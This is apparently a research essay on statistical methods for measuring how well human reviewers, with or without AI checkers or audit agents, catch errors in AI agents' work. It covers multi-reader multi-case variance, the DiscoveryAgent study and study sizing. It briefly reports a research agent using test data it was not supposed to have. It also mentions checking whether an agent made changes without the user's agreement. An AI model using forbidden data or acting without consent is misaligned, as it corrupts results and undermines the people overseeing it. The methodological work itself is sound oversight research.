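A count of located errors is hard to interpret without a count of false positives. *Keep calm and carry on* describes an experiment in which reviewers for the medical journal BMJ read papers with nine major planted errors and found an average of 2.6 to 3.0, or about 30%. Litvak's best AI system found 71 of 100 errors. The papers and errors were different, and Litvak did not measure false positives, so these results don't show that AI is now more than twice as good as those reviewers.

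### What to record, and how to weigh it

Reviewers should first make the decision they would make at work, then give a rating. The FDA wants sensitivity and specificity to come from an explicit decision, such as whether to recall the patient, and suggests asking for a consistent rating immediately afterwards. If experimenters collect only ratings, they have to guess the rating at which each reviewer's decision would have changed.

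Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' last study is a good example to follow. Participants answered yes or no to whether the result was correct, rated their confidence from 1 to 7, then explained why. Experimenters can combine the verdict and confidence rating into a 14-point suspicion scale, from a fully confident "correct" to a fully confident "incorrect", and use it to plot an ROC curve. They can use the explanations to score each error separately. The researchers stopped the clock when participants submitted the verdict, so the recorded time excluded the rest of the form.

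If reviewers can also repair the work, experimenters need to record whether the repair succeeded. Some participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study recognised a defect but failed to fix it. *SecondChance* asks whether the error was gone at the end, and also whether the agent had made any other change without the user's agreement.

Costs can then settle comparisons in which one arm has more hits and more false alarms. If *p* is the share of faulty work, the expected cost per case is *p* × miss rate × cost of a miss + (1 − *p*) × false-alarm rate × cost of a false alarm. Suppose a checker's warnings raise the catch rate from 70% to 80% and the false-alarm rate from 10% to 25%, and each false alarm wastes an hour of work worth $100:

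| Per 1,000 changes, 20 of them faulty | Without warnings | With warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Missed errors | 6 | 4 |
| False alarms | 98 | 245 |
| Total cost if a miss costs $10,000 | $69,800 | $64,500 |
| Total cost if a miss costs $5,000 | $39,800 | $44,500 |

The warnings prevent two misses but add 147 false alarms, so they save money only if a miss costs more than $7,350. Reporting this break-even figure lets readers who disagree about the costs draw their own conclusions. The calculation should also include review time. If the warnings add two minutes to each review, the extra 33 hours cost $3,300, which cancels most of the $5,300 saving in the first comparison.

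When errors differ greatly in severity, each should have its own penalty, set before the study begins. A rejection like Ben's, if it goes back to the agent, receives the penalty for a false alarm and possibly also the penalty for a miss.

### The DiscoveryAgent study

In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) tested whether an *audit agent*, which answers questions about another agent's research by searching its code and records, helps people find errors. They started with an AI-written paper about a real project on predicting the effects of protein mutations. Language models proposed 75 ways to misrepresent the results. The researchers discarded duplicates and those that seemed too easy or nearly impossible to find. They then had a model write the remaining 36 into the paper.

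Eight people each had an hour to review the work. Four, chosen at random, had the paper and the code but could not use AI tools. The other four had the paper, the code, the research agent's records and the audit agent.

| | Paper and code only | With records and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reports per person | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Different planted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| Share of the 36 planted errors | 0.7% | 9.7% |
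| Reports that matched a planted error | 1 of 21 (5%) | 14 of 33 (42%) |
| Unmatched reports per person | 5.0 | 4.75 |

The abstract describes this as finding 14 times as many "valid errors". The ratio is so large because the unaided group found only one planted error. The aided reviewers still missed about nine in ten. But they made no more unmatched reports per person than the unaided reviewers, so they did not find more planted errors just by reporting more problems.

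To count as a match, a report had to identify the specific claim the researchers had altered. A language model did the matching without information about who wrote each report or which group they were in. It gave the same answer in all five runs for 53 of the 54 reports, and the researchers settled two reports by hand. This consistency is reassuring, but it doesn't establish that the matches were correct, since a model can repeat the same mistake in every run.

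This rule counts only the planted alterations that people recovered, not all the valid errors they found. Nobody reported whether the 39 unmatched reports were right. In the same project, an audit agent traced some of the research agent's predictions to test data that the research agent was not supposed to have. A reviewer who reported a serious error like that would get no credit, because nobody had planted it. Blind judging of the unmatched reports would show whether the audit agent also helped people find real errors that were not planted, or whether the unaided group had found some that the scoring ignored.

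The two groups differed in both their access to the records and their access to AI, so the study can't separate their effects. An ordinary coding agent given only the paper and code might have helped just as much. The study also had no arm in which the audit agent reviewed the paper alone. In a separate automated test, a similar auditor judged lists of 50 claims, half of them corrupted, and scored an F1 of 0.965. (F1 combines the share of corrupted claims it caught with the share of claims it flagged that were actually corrupted, and a perfect score is 1.) Checking a list is easier than finding errors in a whole paper, but the contrast with 3.5 out of 36 raises the possibility that the people held the audit agent back.

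The most serious limitation is that everyone reviewed the same paper. Four people per group are enough to estimate roughly how much reviewers differ, but estimating how much papers differ requires more than one paper. Having 36 errors doesn't solve this, because they all share a subject, a codebase and a set of records. Recruiting 400 more reviewers would give a precise estimate of the audit agent's value for this paper but almost no information about its value for others.

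There is good reason to expect the next paper to be different. The researchers chose alterations that contradicted the code or the records, which an audit agent can look up. In the automated test, the auditor's score fell to 0.268 when it had only the report. If a paper's records faithfully describe a badly designed experiment, checking them may help much less. To support a claim about papers in general, Queen's team would need to plant errors in a sample of papers and include differences among those papers in the uncertainty.

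## Analysing results when both reviewers and cases vary

Queen's team could conclude little about other papers because all eight people reviewed the same one. A study with only a few cases has a milder form of this problem. Suppose 36 reviewers each judge six faulty pieces of agent work (the numbers of people and tasks in Dissanayake and colleagues' study), once with a checker's warnings and once without. For each case, a reviewer scores +1 if she caught the error only with the warnings, −1 if she caught it only without them, and 0 if the warnings made no difference. The average of these 216 scores is the estimated gain in the catch rate. Its margin of error is much wider than it would be if 216 different people had each judged a different case.

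### Why the 216 scores are not independent

Each of the 216 scores shares its reviewer with five others and its case with 35 others. If the warning about missing refunds names the exact line of code, it will help most of the 36 reviewers, so their scores will largely reflect the same fact about that case. Warnings about other errors will be better or worse, and having more people review the refund case reveals nothing about those warnings.

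Even a weak correlation between scores matters when many reviewers judge the same case. If the correlation is 0.1, 36 scores are equivalent to 36/(1 + 35 × 0.1) = 8 independent scores, and adding more reviewers can never raise that number above 10. The problem can be worse with AI judges. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a panel of nine models from seven families that amounted to about two independent votes because the models shared errors. The same formula gives a correlation of about 0.44 for that panel.

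### Splitting the variance into three parts

With J reviewers and N cases, and every reviewer judging every case in both arms, the variance of the difference between the arms is:

V_R/J + V_C/N + V_RC/(JN)

V_R is the variance among reviewers in how much the warnings help them on average across all possible cases. V_C is the variance among cases in how much the warnings help on average across all possible reviewers. V_RC covers whatever is particular to one reviewer on one case. For example, the reviewer may know the billing library well, or may have happened to look at the right line that day.

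All three parts describe the difference between the arms. A reviewer who is excellent with and without warnings doesn't add to V_R, and a case that is equally hard in both arms doesn't add to V_C.

Suppose V_R is 0.01, V_C is 0.04 and V_RC is 0.35. The gain from warnings then has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points among reviewers and 20 among cases. With 36 reviewers and six cases:

| Part | Value | Divided by | Contribution |
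|---|---|---|---|
| V_R | 0.01 | 36 | 0.0003 |
| V_C | 0.04 | 6 | 0.0067 |
| V_RC | 0.35 | 216 | 0.0016 |
| Total | | | 0.0086 |

The square root of the total gives a standard error of about 9.3 percentage points. Someone who treated all 216 scores as independent would divide the whole 0.40 by 216, take the square root, and get about 4.3 points. A measured gain of 10 points would then seem to be 2.3 standard errors from zero and look statistically significant, when it is really 1.1 standard errors from zero and could easily be chance.

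V_C is much smaller than V_RC but contributes four times as much to the total, because we divide it by only six. Even with unlimited reviewers, the standard error would be 8.2 points.

### Pseudovalues: the Dorfman-Berbaum-Metz method

Researchers have to estimate these components from their data. That is fairly simple for a catch rate, where every judgement is right or wrong, but harder for the AUC, which describes a whole set of cases. No single case has an AUC. In 1992, Dorfman, Berbaum and Metz dealt with this by measuring how much each case contributes:

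1. Calculate the AUC, or another measure of accuracy, for one reviewer in one arm.
2. Leave out one case and calculate it again.
3. Multiply the first result by N and subtract N − 1 times the second. The answer is the *pseudovalue* for that case.
4. Repeat this for every case, reviewer and arm.
5. Apply an analysis of variance to the pseudovalues, treating reviewers and cases as random samples, to test whether the arms differ by more than chance would explain.

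Leaving out one case at a time is called the *jackknife*. Suppose a reviewer catches 14 of 20 errors. If we leave out an error she caught, her rate is 13/19 and the pseudovalue is 20 × 14/20 − 19 × 13/19 = 1. If we leave out one she missed, her rate is 14/19 and the pseudovalue is 14 − 14 = 0. So the pseudovalues for a catch rate are the original hits and misses, scored 1 and 0, while those for an AUC are usually fractions.

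The analysis treats pseudovalues as independent observations, although each depends on the whole set of cases. *Obuchowski Rockette (OR) Analysis*, a chapter of an online book, reports the statistician Stephen Hillis's view that the method works but lacks firm statistical foundations. *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, which tested cardiologists with and without AI, still used it for both the AUC and sensitivity.

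### The Obuchowski-Rockette model

Obuchowski and Rockette (1995) avoided pseudovalues by modelling each reviewer's overall score in each arm:

θᵢⱼ = μ + τᵢ + Rⱼ + (τR)ᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼ

Here θᵢⱼ is the catch rate or AUC of reviewer j in arm i, μ is the overall average, and τᵢ is the effect of the arm. Rⱼ is the reviewer's general skill, and (τR)ᵢⱼ is the extra amount by which she does better or worse in arm i. The error term εᵢⱼ reflects which cases happened to be in the study and her own inconsistency.

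In an ordinary analysis of variance the errors are independent. Here they are correlated, because an unusually easy set of cases raises everybody's score. The model has three covariances to describe this:

| | Same arm | Different arms |
|---|---|---|
| **Same reviewer** | (the error variance itself) | Cov1 |
| **Different reviewers** | Cov2 | Cov3 |

The test statistic for a difference between the arms is:

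F = MS(T) / [MS(TR) + J × max(Cov2 − Cov3, 0)]

With two arms, MS(T) is J/2 times the squared difference between their average scores. MS(TR) measures how much that difference varies from reviewer to reviewer. A case that favours one arm for every reviewer shifts all their differences together, so MS(TR) doesn't capture the uncertainty from such cases, and the last term adds it. Cov2 exceeds Cov3 when reviewers' scores rise and fall together more within an arm than between arms, which happens when some cases suit one arm better.

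*MRMCaov for R User Guide* (Smith and Hillis, 2025) applies this to an older study in which five radiologists looked for tears in the aortic wall with two kinds of MRI. Each radiologist rated all 114 patients with both. If a rating of 3 or more out of 5 counts as a detection, the radiologists detected 82.2% of the 45 tears with cine MRI and 92.0% with spin-echo MRI. MS(T) is 0.0239, MS(TR) is 0.0018 and Cov2 − Cov3 is 0.00035, so F is 0.0239/(0.0018 + 5 × 0.00035), or 6.69 when calculated from the unrounded values.

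We can convert their output into the three components. V_R is twice the variance of (τR)ᵢⱼ, V_C is 2N(Cov2 − Cov3), and V_RC is 2N(error variance − Cov1 − Cov2 + Cov3). With N = 45, the components are 0.0016, 0.032 and 0.092. They give a standard error of 3.8 percentage points for the difference, the same as in the software's output. Treating the 225 pairs of readings as independent would have given 2.4 percentage points.

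The result also depends on the measure. Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, compare AUCs from the same ratings and get a p-value of 0.052, compared with 0.020 for detection rates. When Smith and Hillis fit smooth ROC curves instead, the p-value is 0.13, and one radiologist's fitted curve has an implausible AUC of exactly 1. Researchers therefore need to choose both the measure and the scoring rule in advance.

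### Hillis's correction and its limits

Converting F to a p-value requires its *degrees of freedom*, which reflect how precisely the study has estimated the denominator. Obuchowski and Rockette originally used the number of arms minus one, times the number of reviewers minus one, which made the test far too cautious. *Obuchowski Rockette (OR) Analysis* describes a simulation of 2,000 studies with no true difference between the arms. A sound test should have wrongly found a difference in about 100 of them, but the original version found none.

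Hillis suggested multiplying the original degrees of freedom by the square of the ratio of the whole denominator to MS(TR). In simulations, the tests then rejected the intended 5% of the time. In the MRI example, this change raises the degrees of freedom from 4 to 15.7 and lowers the p-value from 0.061 to 0.020. Hillis and colleagues had also shown in 2005 that the Dorfman-Berbaum-Metz and Obuchowski-Rockette F statistics have the same form. With jackknife covariances and the new degrees of freedom, the two methods are now equivalent for studies in which every reviewer judges every case under every condition. The Obuchowski-Rockette method also works with other ways of estimating the covariances and with several incomplete designs.

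Hillis's formula suits medical studies, which usually have few readers and many cases, but studies of agents often have many reviewers and few cases. For 36 reviewers and six cases with the components above, the formula gives about 713 degrees of freedom, as if the researchers knew the margin of error almost exactly. But most of the variance comes from differences among cases, and the researchers would have only six cases from which to estimate it. Satterthwaite's approximation, a standard rule for combining uncertain variances, gives about 5 degrees of freedom when it includes the uncertainty in the case component. The 95% confidence interval then widens from 18 percentage points either side of the estimate to about 23. Researchers therefore can't rely on established software alone for a trustworthy interval when a study has many reviewers and few cases.

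### Treating reviewers or cases as fixed

So far, both reviewers and cases have been *random factors*, which means they are treated as samples from larger groups to which the result should apply. Researchers can instead treat either one as *fixed*, which limits the conclusion to the reviewers or cases in the study.

If reviewers are fixed, V_R/J disappears from the variance. In the Obuchowski-Rockette test, the denominator becomes the error variance − Cov1 + (J − 1)(Cov2 − Cov3), and one compares the result with a chi-squared distribution. If cases are fixed, V_C/N disappears and F is simply MS(T)/MS(TR). With two arms, this is the same as a paired t-test on the reviewers' scores. The MRI data give these results for the 9.8-point difference:

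| Treated as random | Standard error (points) | 95% confidence interval (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers and patients | 3.8 | 1.8 to 17.8 | 0.020 |
| Patients only | 3.3 | 3.2 to 16.3 | 0.003 |
| Readers only | 2.7 | 2.3 to 17.2 | 0.022 |

The last row has the smallest standard error but not the smallest p-value, because five readers leave only four degrees of freedom.

Treating reviewers as fixed makes sense for a company where the same four engineers will continue to approve every change. Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers, preferably more, for conclusions about readers in general, and suggest treating readers as fixed if there are fewer. Treating cases as fixed is harder to justify for agent work, since next month's errors will be new. In the 36-by-6 example, it gives a standard error of 4.4 points, almost the same as the 4.3 from assuming independence.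 An analyst who ignores the fact that reviewers saw the same cases is therefore in effect drawing conclusions about those six errors alone. Hillis and Schartz write that researchers all too often don't state whether their conclusions apply to new readers, new cases or both.

### Gallas's method for incomplete designs

Reviewers of agent work can rarely judge every case in every arm. Gallas's approach can still be used because it works for arbitrary study designs. It uses *U-statistics*, which are averages over all suitable pairs of observations, and needs no model of how reviewers behave.

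To see how it works, take the scores of +1, 0 and −1 again and suppose the true average gain is 0.10. Multiply the scores together in pairs and average the products for each type of pair. With the components above, the expected averages are:

| Pair of scores | Average product |
|---|---|
| Different reviewers, different cases | 0.01 |
| Same reviewer, different cases | 0.02 |
| Different reviewers, same case | 0.05 |
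| A score with itself | 0.41 |

The first row is the square of the average gain. Sharing a reviewer adds 0.01, which is V_R, and sharing a case adds 0.04, which is V_C. The remaining 0.35 is V_RC. To get the variance of the overall result, the analyst weights these averages by how often each type of pair occurs in the study and subtracts the square of the average gain. If some reviewers skip some cases, only the weights change.

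In the earlier allocation of 24 changes to 12 reviewers, nobody judges the same change in both arms, so there are no individual differences to multiply. The analyst instead calculates the variance of each arm's catch rate, adds the two variances, and subtracts twice the covariance between the catch rates. That covariance comes from pairs of judgements in opposite arms that share a reviewer or a change.

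The same principle applies to the AUC, but Gallas splits the variance into seven parts instead of three because the sound cases, the faulty cases and their interactions contribute separately.

Song, Xu and Xiong, in *Evaluating MRMC Studies with Binary Endpoints*, caution that estimates from this approach may vary more than those from a model. They also review the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples of reviewers, sound cases and faulty cases from the study's data. The bootstrap needs no model either, but it can't make six cases represent the range of an agent's errors. If every reviewer catches every error, every new sample will also have a catch rate of 100%, and the bootstrap estimate of uncertainty will wrongly be zero.

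### Logistic regression for yes-or-no judgements

The Dorfman-Berbaum-Metz and Obuchowski-Rockette methods treat a catch rate as a quantity that can vary freely, although it can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%. In the MRI example, the upper limit for spin-echo detection works out at 100.7%, which the software cuts to 100%. A *mixed-effects logistic regression* avoids this by modelling the log-odds of each correct judgement:

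log-odds = μ + arm + reviewer + case + (arm × reviewer) + (arm × case) + (reviewer × case)

The arm is a fixed effect and the other terms are random. The model still works when some judgements are missing, and researchers can add information such as years of experience. Song and colleagues warn that the calculation may not converge on an answer, which is most likely when there is too little data to estimate so many variances.

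They also warn against setting all the random effects to zero when converting the model's output into a catch rate. This gives the rate for a typical reviewer on a typical case, not the average over all reviewers and cases. Suppose the typical rate is 80%, and differences among reviewers and cases have a combined standard deviation of 2 on the log-odds scale. The average catch rate is then only about 70%, because rates can fall further below 80% than they can rise above it. The correct calculation averages over the random effects, which statisticians call integrating them out.

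The model needs both interaction terms that involve the arm. Without them, it assumes that warnings change the odds equally for every reviewer and every error, and the standard error for the difference between arms will usually be too small. *McNemar's test*, an older method for paired yes-or-no results, has a similar weakness here. It compares the number of pairs in which only one arm was right with the number in which only the other was. The published MRI figures imply that only spin-echo led to detection in 26 of the 225 pairs of readings, and only cine did in 4. McNemar's test on all 225 pairs gives a p-value of 0.00006, compared with 0.020 from the Obuchowski-Rockette method. The smaller p-value is strong evidence of a difference among these readers and patients, but it overstates the evidence about new ones.

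Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Analysis of Binary Diagnostic Tests*, describe a free package, MRMCbinary, that offers a related method called conditional logistic regression. Its score test for two arms is equivalent to McNemar's test, so the same caution applies to its p-values. The package also requires a fully crossed study. These are the main options:

| Method | Software | Least reliable when |
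|---|---|---|
| Obuchowski-Rockette or Dorfman-Berbaum-Metz | MRMCaov (R) | There are few cases, or rates are close to 0% or 100% |
| Gallas's U-statistics | iMRMC (R or Java) | Few reviewers or cases make the variance estimate unstable |
| Mixed-effects logistic regression | General statistics packages | The model doesn't converge or leaves out arm interactions |
| Conditional logistic regression | MRMCbinary (R) | The benefit varies among reviewers or cases |

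For a study with a reasonable number of both reviewers and cases, a sensible plan is to use Gallas's method or the Obuchowski-Rockette method for the main result and a mixed model as a check. If the results differ greatly, the data are probably too limited to support either one. Some studies use different methods for different measures. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, for example, reports the AUC from an Obuchowski-Rockette analysis and sensitivity and specificity from mixed models. When only one of two measures reaches significance in such a study, the difference in method may be part of the reason.

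### Repeated runs of the agent

Because an agent's work varies from run to run, V_C combines two things: differences among tasks, and differences among the agent's runs of one task. With N tasks and K recorded runs of each, V_C/N becomes:

V_task/N + V_run/(NK)

If there is only one run per task, researchers can't tell whether warnings help more with some tasks or just happened to suit some runs. The overall margin of error is still valid, provided they didn't pick the runs for being interesting.

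Suppose the variance of 0.04 consists of 0.015 for tasks and 0.025 for runs. Recording four runs of each of the six tasks, and showing each reviewer one run per task, reduces the standard error from 9.3 points to 7.4. Using 24 different tasks with one run each, and giving each reviewer six of them, reduces it to 6.0 with the same amount of reviewing. New tasks help more because each one also adds a new run, so repeated runs are mainly useful when suitable tasks are scarce.

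Both arms should show the same recorded runs where possible, so that neither gets more conspicuous errors by luck.

*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) shows how much runs and reviewers can vary. AI agents analysed four datasets many times, and their results diverged. Three reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics each judged the same 40 analyses for major errors. Their average agreement was 0.30, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because the 40 analyses came from only four datasets, the 120 judgements are weak evidence about a fifth dataset, however carefully the reviewers worked.

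The researchers also had an AI reviewer check all 160 reported analyses. It passed 137 of them, or 86%, with a 95% confidence interval of 84.9% to 86.7%. An interval this narrow seems to reflect only the variation among three runs of the AI reviewer on a fixed set of cases, so it mainly describes how consistent the reviewer is. If we treat the 160 analyses as a random sample, the interval is about 80% to 91%, and allowing for the four datasets would probably widen it further.

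### Several errors within one case

Planting many errors in each case adds less information than spreading them over more cases, because errors in the same piece of work, like the 36 in Queen's study, have much in common. The variance of the average catch rate has one part for differences among cases and another for differences among errors within a case. For example, the best system that Litvak tested caught 71 of 100 errors in ten papers. The standard error of that catch rate would be 4.5 percentage points if the errors were independent, but it is 6.3 if a tenth of the variance lies between papers.

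The simplest remedy is to keep the errors from one case together in the analysis. In *Effect of Image Enhancement Filters on the Detection of Periapical Radiolucent Lesions*, a dental study, observers judged four teeth on each X-ray, and the researchers calculated pseudovalues by leaving out one of the 56 cases at a time rather than one tooth. *Evaluating the effectiveness of abbreviated breast MRI (abMRI) interpretation training* instead used a mixed model that accounted for several readers of each scan and for two breasts from the same woman.

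Errors in a piece of agent work may depend on each other more than teeth in the same mouth do. A wrong assumption early in a run can cause five later mistakes, and a reviewer who spots the assumption will catch them all. Scoring such a chain as one error is safer. Catching one error can also make catching others less likely, because a reviewer who has found a reason to reject the work may stop looking. A mixed model with a random effect for each case can't represent this properly, since it assumes that catching one error either makes catching the others more likely or makes no difference. If the decision is only whether to accept the work, researchers can avoid the issue by using one catch-or-miss result per case.

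### A study of 11 radiologists and 564 brain scans

In *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments*, Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues (2025) applied these methods to an unusually hard task. Doctors often inject a contrast agent before an MRI scan so that certain tumours show up. Eleven London radiologists looked at scans made without the agent and predicted whether it would reveal such a tumour. They judged each case first alone and then, within the same week, with an AI model's prediction. The researchers also tested the reverse, combining the model's prediction with the radiologist's answer and confidence.

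| | Radiologist alone | Radiologist with model | Model alone | Model with radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.729 | 0.837 | 0.908 | 0.914 |
| Sensitivity | 79.8% | 89.3% | 92.0% | 91.0% |
| Specificity | 51.5% | 56.7% | 72.7% | 77.9% |
| Accuracy | 69.8% | 74.3% | 82.4% | 84.1% |

Each radiologist judged 100 cases, half of them with the tumour type in question. Any two radiologists shared only 2 to 18 cases, so the 1,100 judgements per arm covered 564 patients. If everyone had read the same 100 cases, V_C would have mattered much more. Teams that study agents could use the same design, because it spreads the reviewing over many cases without asking anyone to judge them all.

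The researchers used MRMCaov for the radiologists' AUC, sensitivity and specificity. The Obuchowski-Rockette model assumes that the covariance is the same for every pair of readers, which can't be exactly true when one pair shares 18 cases and another shares two. This matters less for the overall average, because its variance depends only on the average covariance, but the researchers would still need a suitable way to estimate that covariance. Smith and Hillis note that the jackknife works for any design, whereas DeLong's method, another option in the package, is for fully crossed studies.

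For accuracy, the researchers instead averaged the radiologists' individual results, and the resulting figures are inconsistent with their sensitivity and specificity figures. They report a balanced accuracy, defined as the average of sensitivity and specificity, of 69.8% for radiologists alone and 74.3% with the model. Averaging their sensitivity and specificity figures gives 65.7% and 73.0%. The gain from the model is therefore 4.5 percentage points using the reported balanced accuracy, or 7.3 using the sensitivity and specificity figures.

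Variance calculations can't correct for the order of the readings. Radiologists always read the cases without AI first, so that they wouldn't remember the model's prediction. This meant they had already seen the cases when they read them with AI. That familiarity, rather than the AI, may explain some of the gain in accuracy and some of the fall in average reading time from 46 seconds to 31.

The study's boldest conclusion, that the best arrangement is a model supported by a radiologist, rests on a difference of 1.7 points in accuracy between the model with and without this support. The published confidence intervals for the model extend exactly five points either side of every estimate of accuracy, sensitivity and specificity, which an ordinary calculation would be very unlikely to produce. Even if these intervals were correct, separate intervals for the two arms wouldn't give the uncertainty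 of the difference, because both arms share the same cases. To support the conclusion, Ruffle's team would need an interval for the difference itself, calculated with both radiologists and patients as random factors.

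## How many reviewers and cases are needed

A team can estimate how wide its confidence interval will be before it recruits anyone, and so decide whether the study is worth running. There are four steps:

1. Choose the smallest difference between the arms that would change a decision.
2. Run a pilot to estimate the variance components.
3. Calculate the *power*, which is the chance of detecting that difference if it is real, for various numbers of reviewers and cases.
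4. Choose the cheapest design with enough power, usually 80%.

### The smallest difference that matters

In the earlier cost example, a checker's warnings added 147 false alarms and 33 hours of review per 1,000 changes, which together cost $18,000. If 20 of those changes are faulty and each miss costs $10,000, each percentage point added to the catch rate saves $2,000. The warnings must therefore raise the catch rate by 9 points to cover their cost, and a study that can detect a 9-point gain will probably detect the benefit of any checker that saves more than it costs.

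A statistically significant result in that study would show only that the gain is above zero. Showing that the checker is worthwhile requires the whole confidence interval to lie above 9 points. The study would have an 80% chance of showing this only if the true gain were about 18 points.

Hillis and Schartz generally advise planning around the smallest difference that matters in practice rather than the difference observed in the pilot. *Sample size estimation*, a chapter of an online book, works through a calculation with the pilot's observed difference and also describes a "best-case" version that adds two standard errors to it. For the MRI study in the previous section, that would double the assumed difference in AUC from 0.044 to about 0.088. Doubling the difference makes a study with four times the variance look adequate, so an optimistic assumption can leave the study too small even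 if every other step was done carefully.

### The sizing grid

In the previous section, the variance components for the gain from warnings were 0.01 for reviewers (V_R), 0.04 for cases (V_C) and 0.35 for the particular combination of reviewer and case (V_RC). With 10 reviewers and 40 faulty cases, the variance of the average gain is 0.01/10 + 0.04/40 + 0.35/400 = 0.0029, so the standard error is 5.4 percentage points.

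For 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level, the true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84). That multiplier assumes that the researchers know the standard error exactly. With few reviewers or cases they don't, so the last column of the table uses larger multipliers from the t-distribution, with degrees of freedom from Satterthwaite's approximation:

| Reviewers | Faulty cases | Hours of review | Standard error (points) | Detectable gain (points) | Corrected for small samples |
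|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 267 | 5.4 | 15.0 | 15.9 |
| 40 | 40 | 1,067 | 3.8 | 10.7 | 11.0 |
| 10 | 160 | 1,067 | 3.8 | 10.7 | 11.6 |
| 30 | 80 | 1,600 | 3.1 | 8.8 | 8.9 |
| 40 | 160 | 4,267 | 2.4 | 6.6 | 6.7 |

The hours assume that every reviewer judges every faulty case in both arms and spends 20 minutes on each judgment. Quadrupling the reviewers gives the same standard error here as quadrupling the cases, but the smallest gain the study can detect is slightly larger with 10 reviewers because the differences among them are estimated less precisely.

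Only the last two designs can reliably detect a 9-point gain. The smallest design in the table would detect one about a third of the time. The earlier allocation of 24 changes to 12 reviewers is smaller still, with only 12 faulty changes, so V_R and V_C give a standard error of 6.5 points even without the variance from individual judgements. This allocation would suit a pilot or a study looking for a very large effect.

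The accuracy of these figures depends on the components. If V_R were 0.02 instead of 0.01, the detectable gain with 30 reviewers and 80 faulty cases would rise from 8.9 to 10.3 points. It is worth recalculating the grid with each component doubled before spending the money.

### Adding the sound cases

The pilot should also estimate separate variance components for the false-alarm rate. Suppose they are 0.002 for reviewers, 0.01 for cases and 0.11 for their combination. With 30 reviewers and 80 sound changes, the standard error for the change in the false-alarm rate is 1.5 points.

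The uncertainty about the false-alarm rate can be compared with that about the catch rate by converting both to money. Among 1,000 changes, 980 are sound, so one point on the false-alarm rate means 9.8 false alarms, or $980. The standard error of 1.5 points is therefore worth about $1,500, while the 3.1 points for the catch rate are worth about $6,300. Adding faulty cases would therefore improve the decision more than adding sound ones. If a miss cost only $1,000, the catch-rate figure would fall to about $630, and adding sound cases would help more.

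Cutting the number of sound changes to 40 would barely affect the precision of the overall cost estimate. But two-thirds of the changes would then be faulty, and reviewers would probably notice. Keeping 80 is safer, although it doubles the review hours in the table.

### Why more reviewers can't rescue six tasks

With six faulty tasks, the standard error can't fall below the 8.2 points calculated earlier, however many people take part. Six cases also give only a rough estimate of how much cases vary. After allowing for that, the study could reliably detect only gains of about 29 points or more. Its chance of detecting a real 10-point gain would be less than one in five.

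This matters because an online experiment can recruit hundreds of participants cheaply, while each planted error takes skilled work to prepare.

### Programs and published tables

Kevin Schartz and Stephen Hillis wrote a free program that does the power calculation for the Obuchowski-Rockette method. The user chooses a study design and says whether readers, cases or both are random. The user also enters the variance estimates and number of cases from a pilot, the difference to detect and the power wanted. The program then lists how many cases the study would need for each number of readers.

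Hillis and Schartz demonstrate it with the five-radiologist MRI study as the pilot and an AUC difference of 0.05 as the target:

| Readers | Patients needed for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 3 | More than 2,000 |
| 5 | 213 |
| 6 | 170 |
| 8 | 134 |

A study with five readers would need only 126 patients if its conclusion applied to those five alone. The program also assumes the same mix of cases as the pilot, so its 213 patients would include 84 with the disease and 129 without. If half the cases in a team's pilot were faulty, the team can't use the output directly for a study in which one in ten is faulty.

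With 40 faulty cases, the components used here correspond to program inputs of 0.005 for the reader-by-arm variance (half of V_R) and any covariances for which Cov2 − Cov3 is 0.0005 and the error variance minus Cov1 is 0.004875. The program uses Hillis's degrees of freedom, so it isn't reliable for sizing a study with six tasks.

Investigators without pilot data can start from published tables. Obuchowski and Hillis (2011), in *Sample size tables for computer-aided detection studies*, based their tables on rough parameter values from two large studies of computer-aided detection and allowed for several findings per patient. They warn that the sample sizes may be larger than many such studies need, and that investigators should use any pilot data they have.

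Obuchowski's tables of 1998 and 2000 can also mislead, because they used the original, overcautious degrees of freedom that Hillis later corrected. According to *Obuchowski Rockette (OR) Analysis*, Robert Wagner doubted that anyone could run a practical study with the numbers of readers and cases in those tables.

Even the tables for computer-aided detection describe readers looking at images. As far as I know, nobody has published comparable variance components for people reviewing agents' work, so the values in this section are illustrations. A pilot study is therefore more important here than in radiology, and researchers could help each other a great deal by publishing their estimates.

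### Are five readers enough?

A common rule of thumb is to use at least five readers. *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve* (Dendumrongsup, Plumb and colleagues, 2014) found a median of six readers in the published studies it reviewed, and 69% of the studies had fewer than ten.

Whether five reviewers are enough depends mainly on V_R. With V_R at 0.01 and unlimited cases, five reviewers give a standard error of 4.5 points. The multiplier for four degrees of freedom is nearly 3.8, so the smallest gain they could reliably detect is about 17 points. Ten reviewers could reliably detect a gain of about 10 points, and twenty a gain of between 6 and 7. In the MRI study, V_R for detection rates was only 0.0016, so five readers with unlimited patients could detect a difference of about 7 points. The rule may therefore work well enough when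 an aid helps every reader by a similar amount, but badly when some people benefit far more than others.

Five reviewers are also too few to show how much the gain from warnings varies from person to person. If the gain has a standard deviation of 10 points among five reviewers, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 6 to 29 points, even if each person's gain is known exactly. *Multireader, multicase receiver operating characteristic analysis* (Obuchowski, Beiden and colleagues, 2004) likewise warns about studies with five or six readers when readers vary greatly. Obuchowski (2000) concluded that four readers are usually too few in that case.

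A study needs a power calculation even if it meets a recommended minimum number of readers. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a 2025 study from Singapore, justifies its 17 readers and 500 cases by citing advice to use at least four readers and by calculating how precisely it would measure a single radiologist's AUC. Neither argument shows how small an improvement from AI the study could detect.

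### Splitting the cases among groups of reviewers

According to *Reducing the number of reader interpretations in MRMC studies*, a typical study of computer-aided detection has 10 to 20 readers and 100 to 300 patients, which requires 2,000 to 12,000 readings. That is feasible when a reading takes a minute or two. In the design with 30 reviewers and 80 faulty changes, each reviewer would spend 53 hours on the faulty changes alone.

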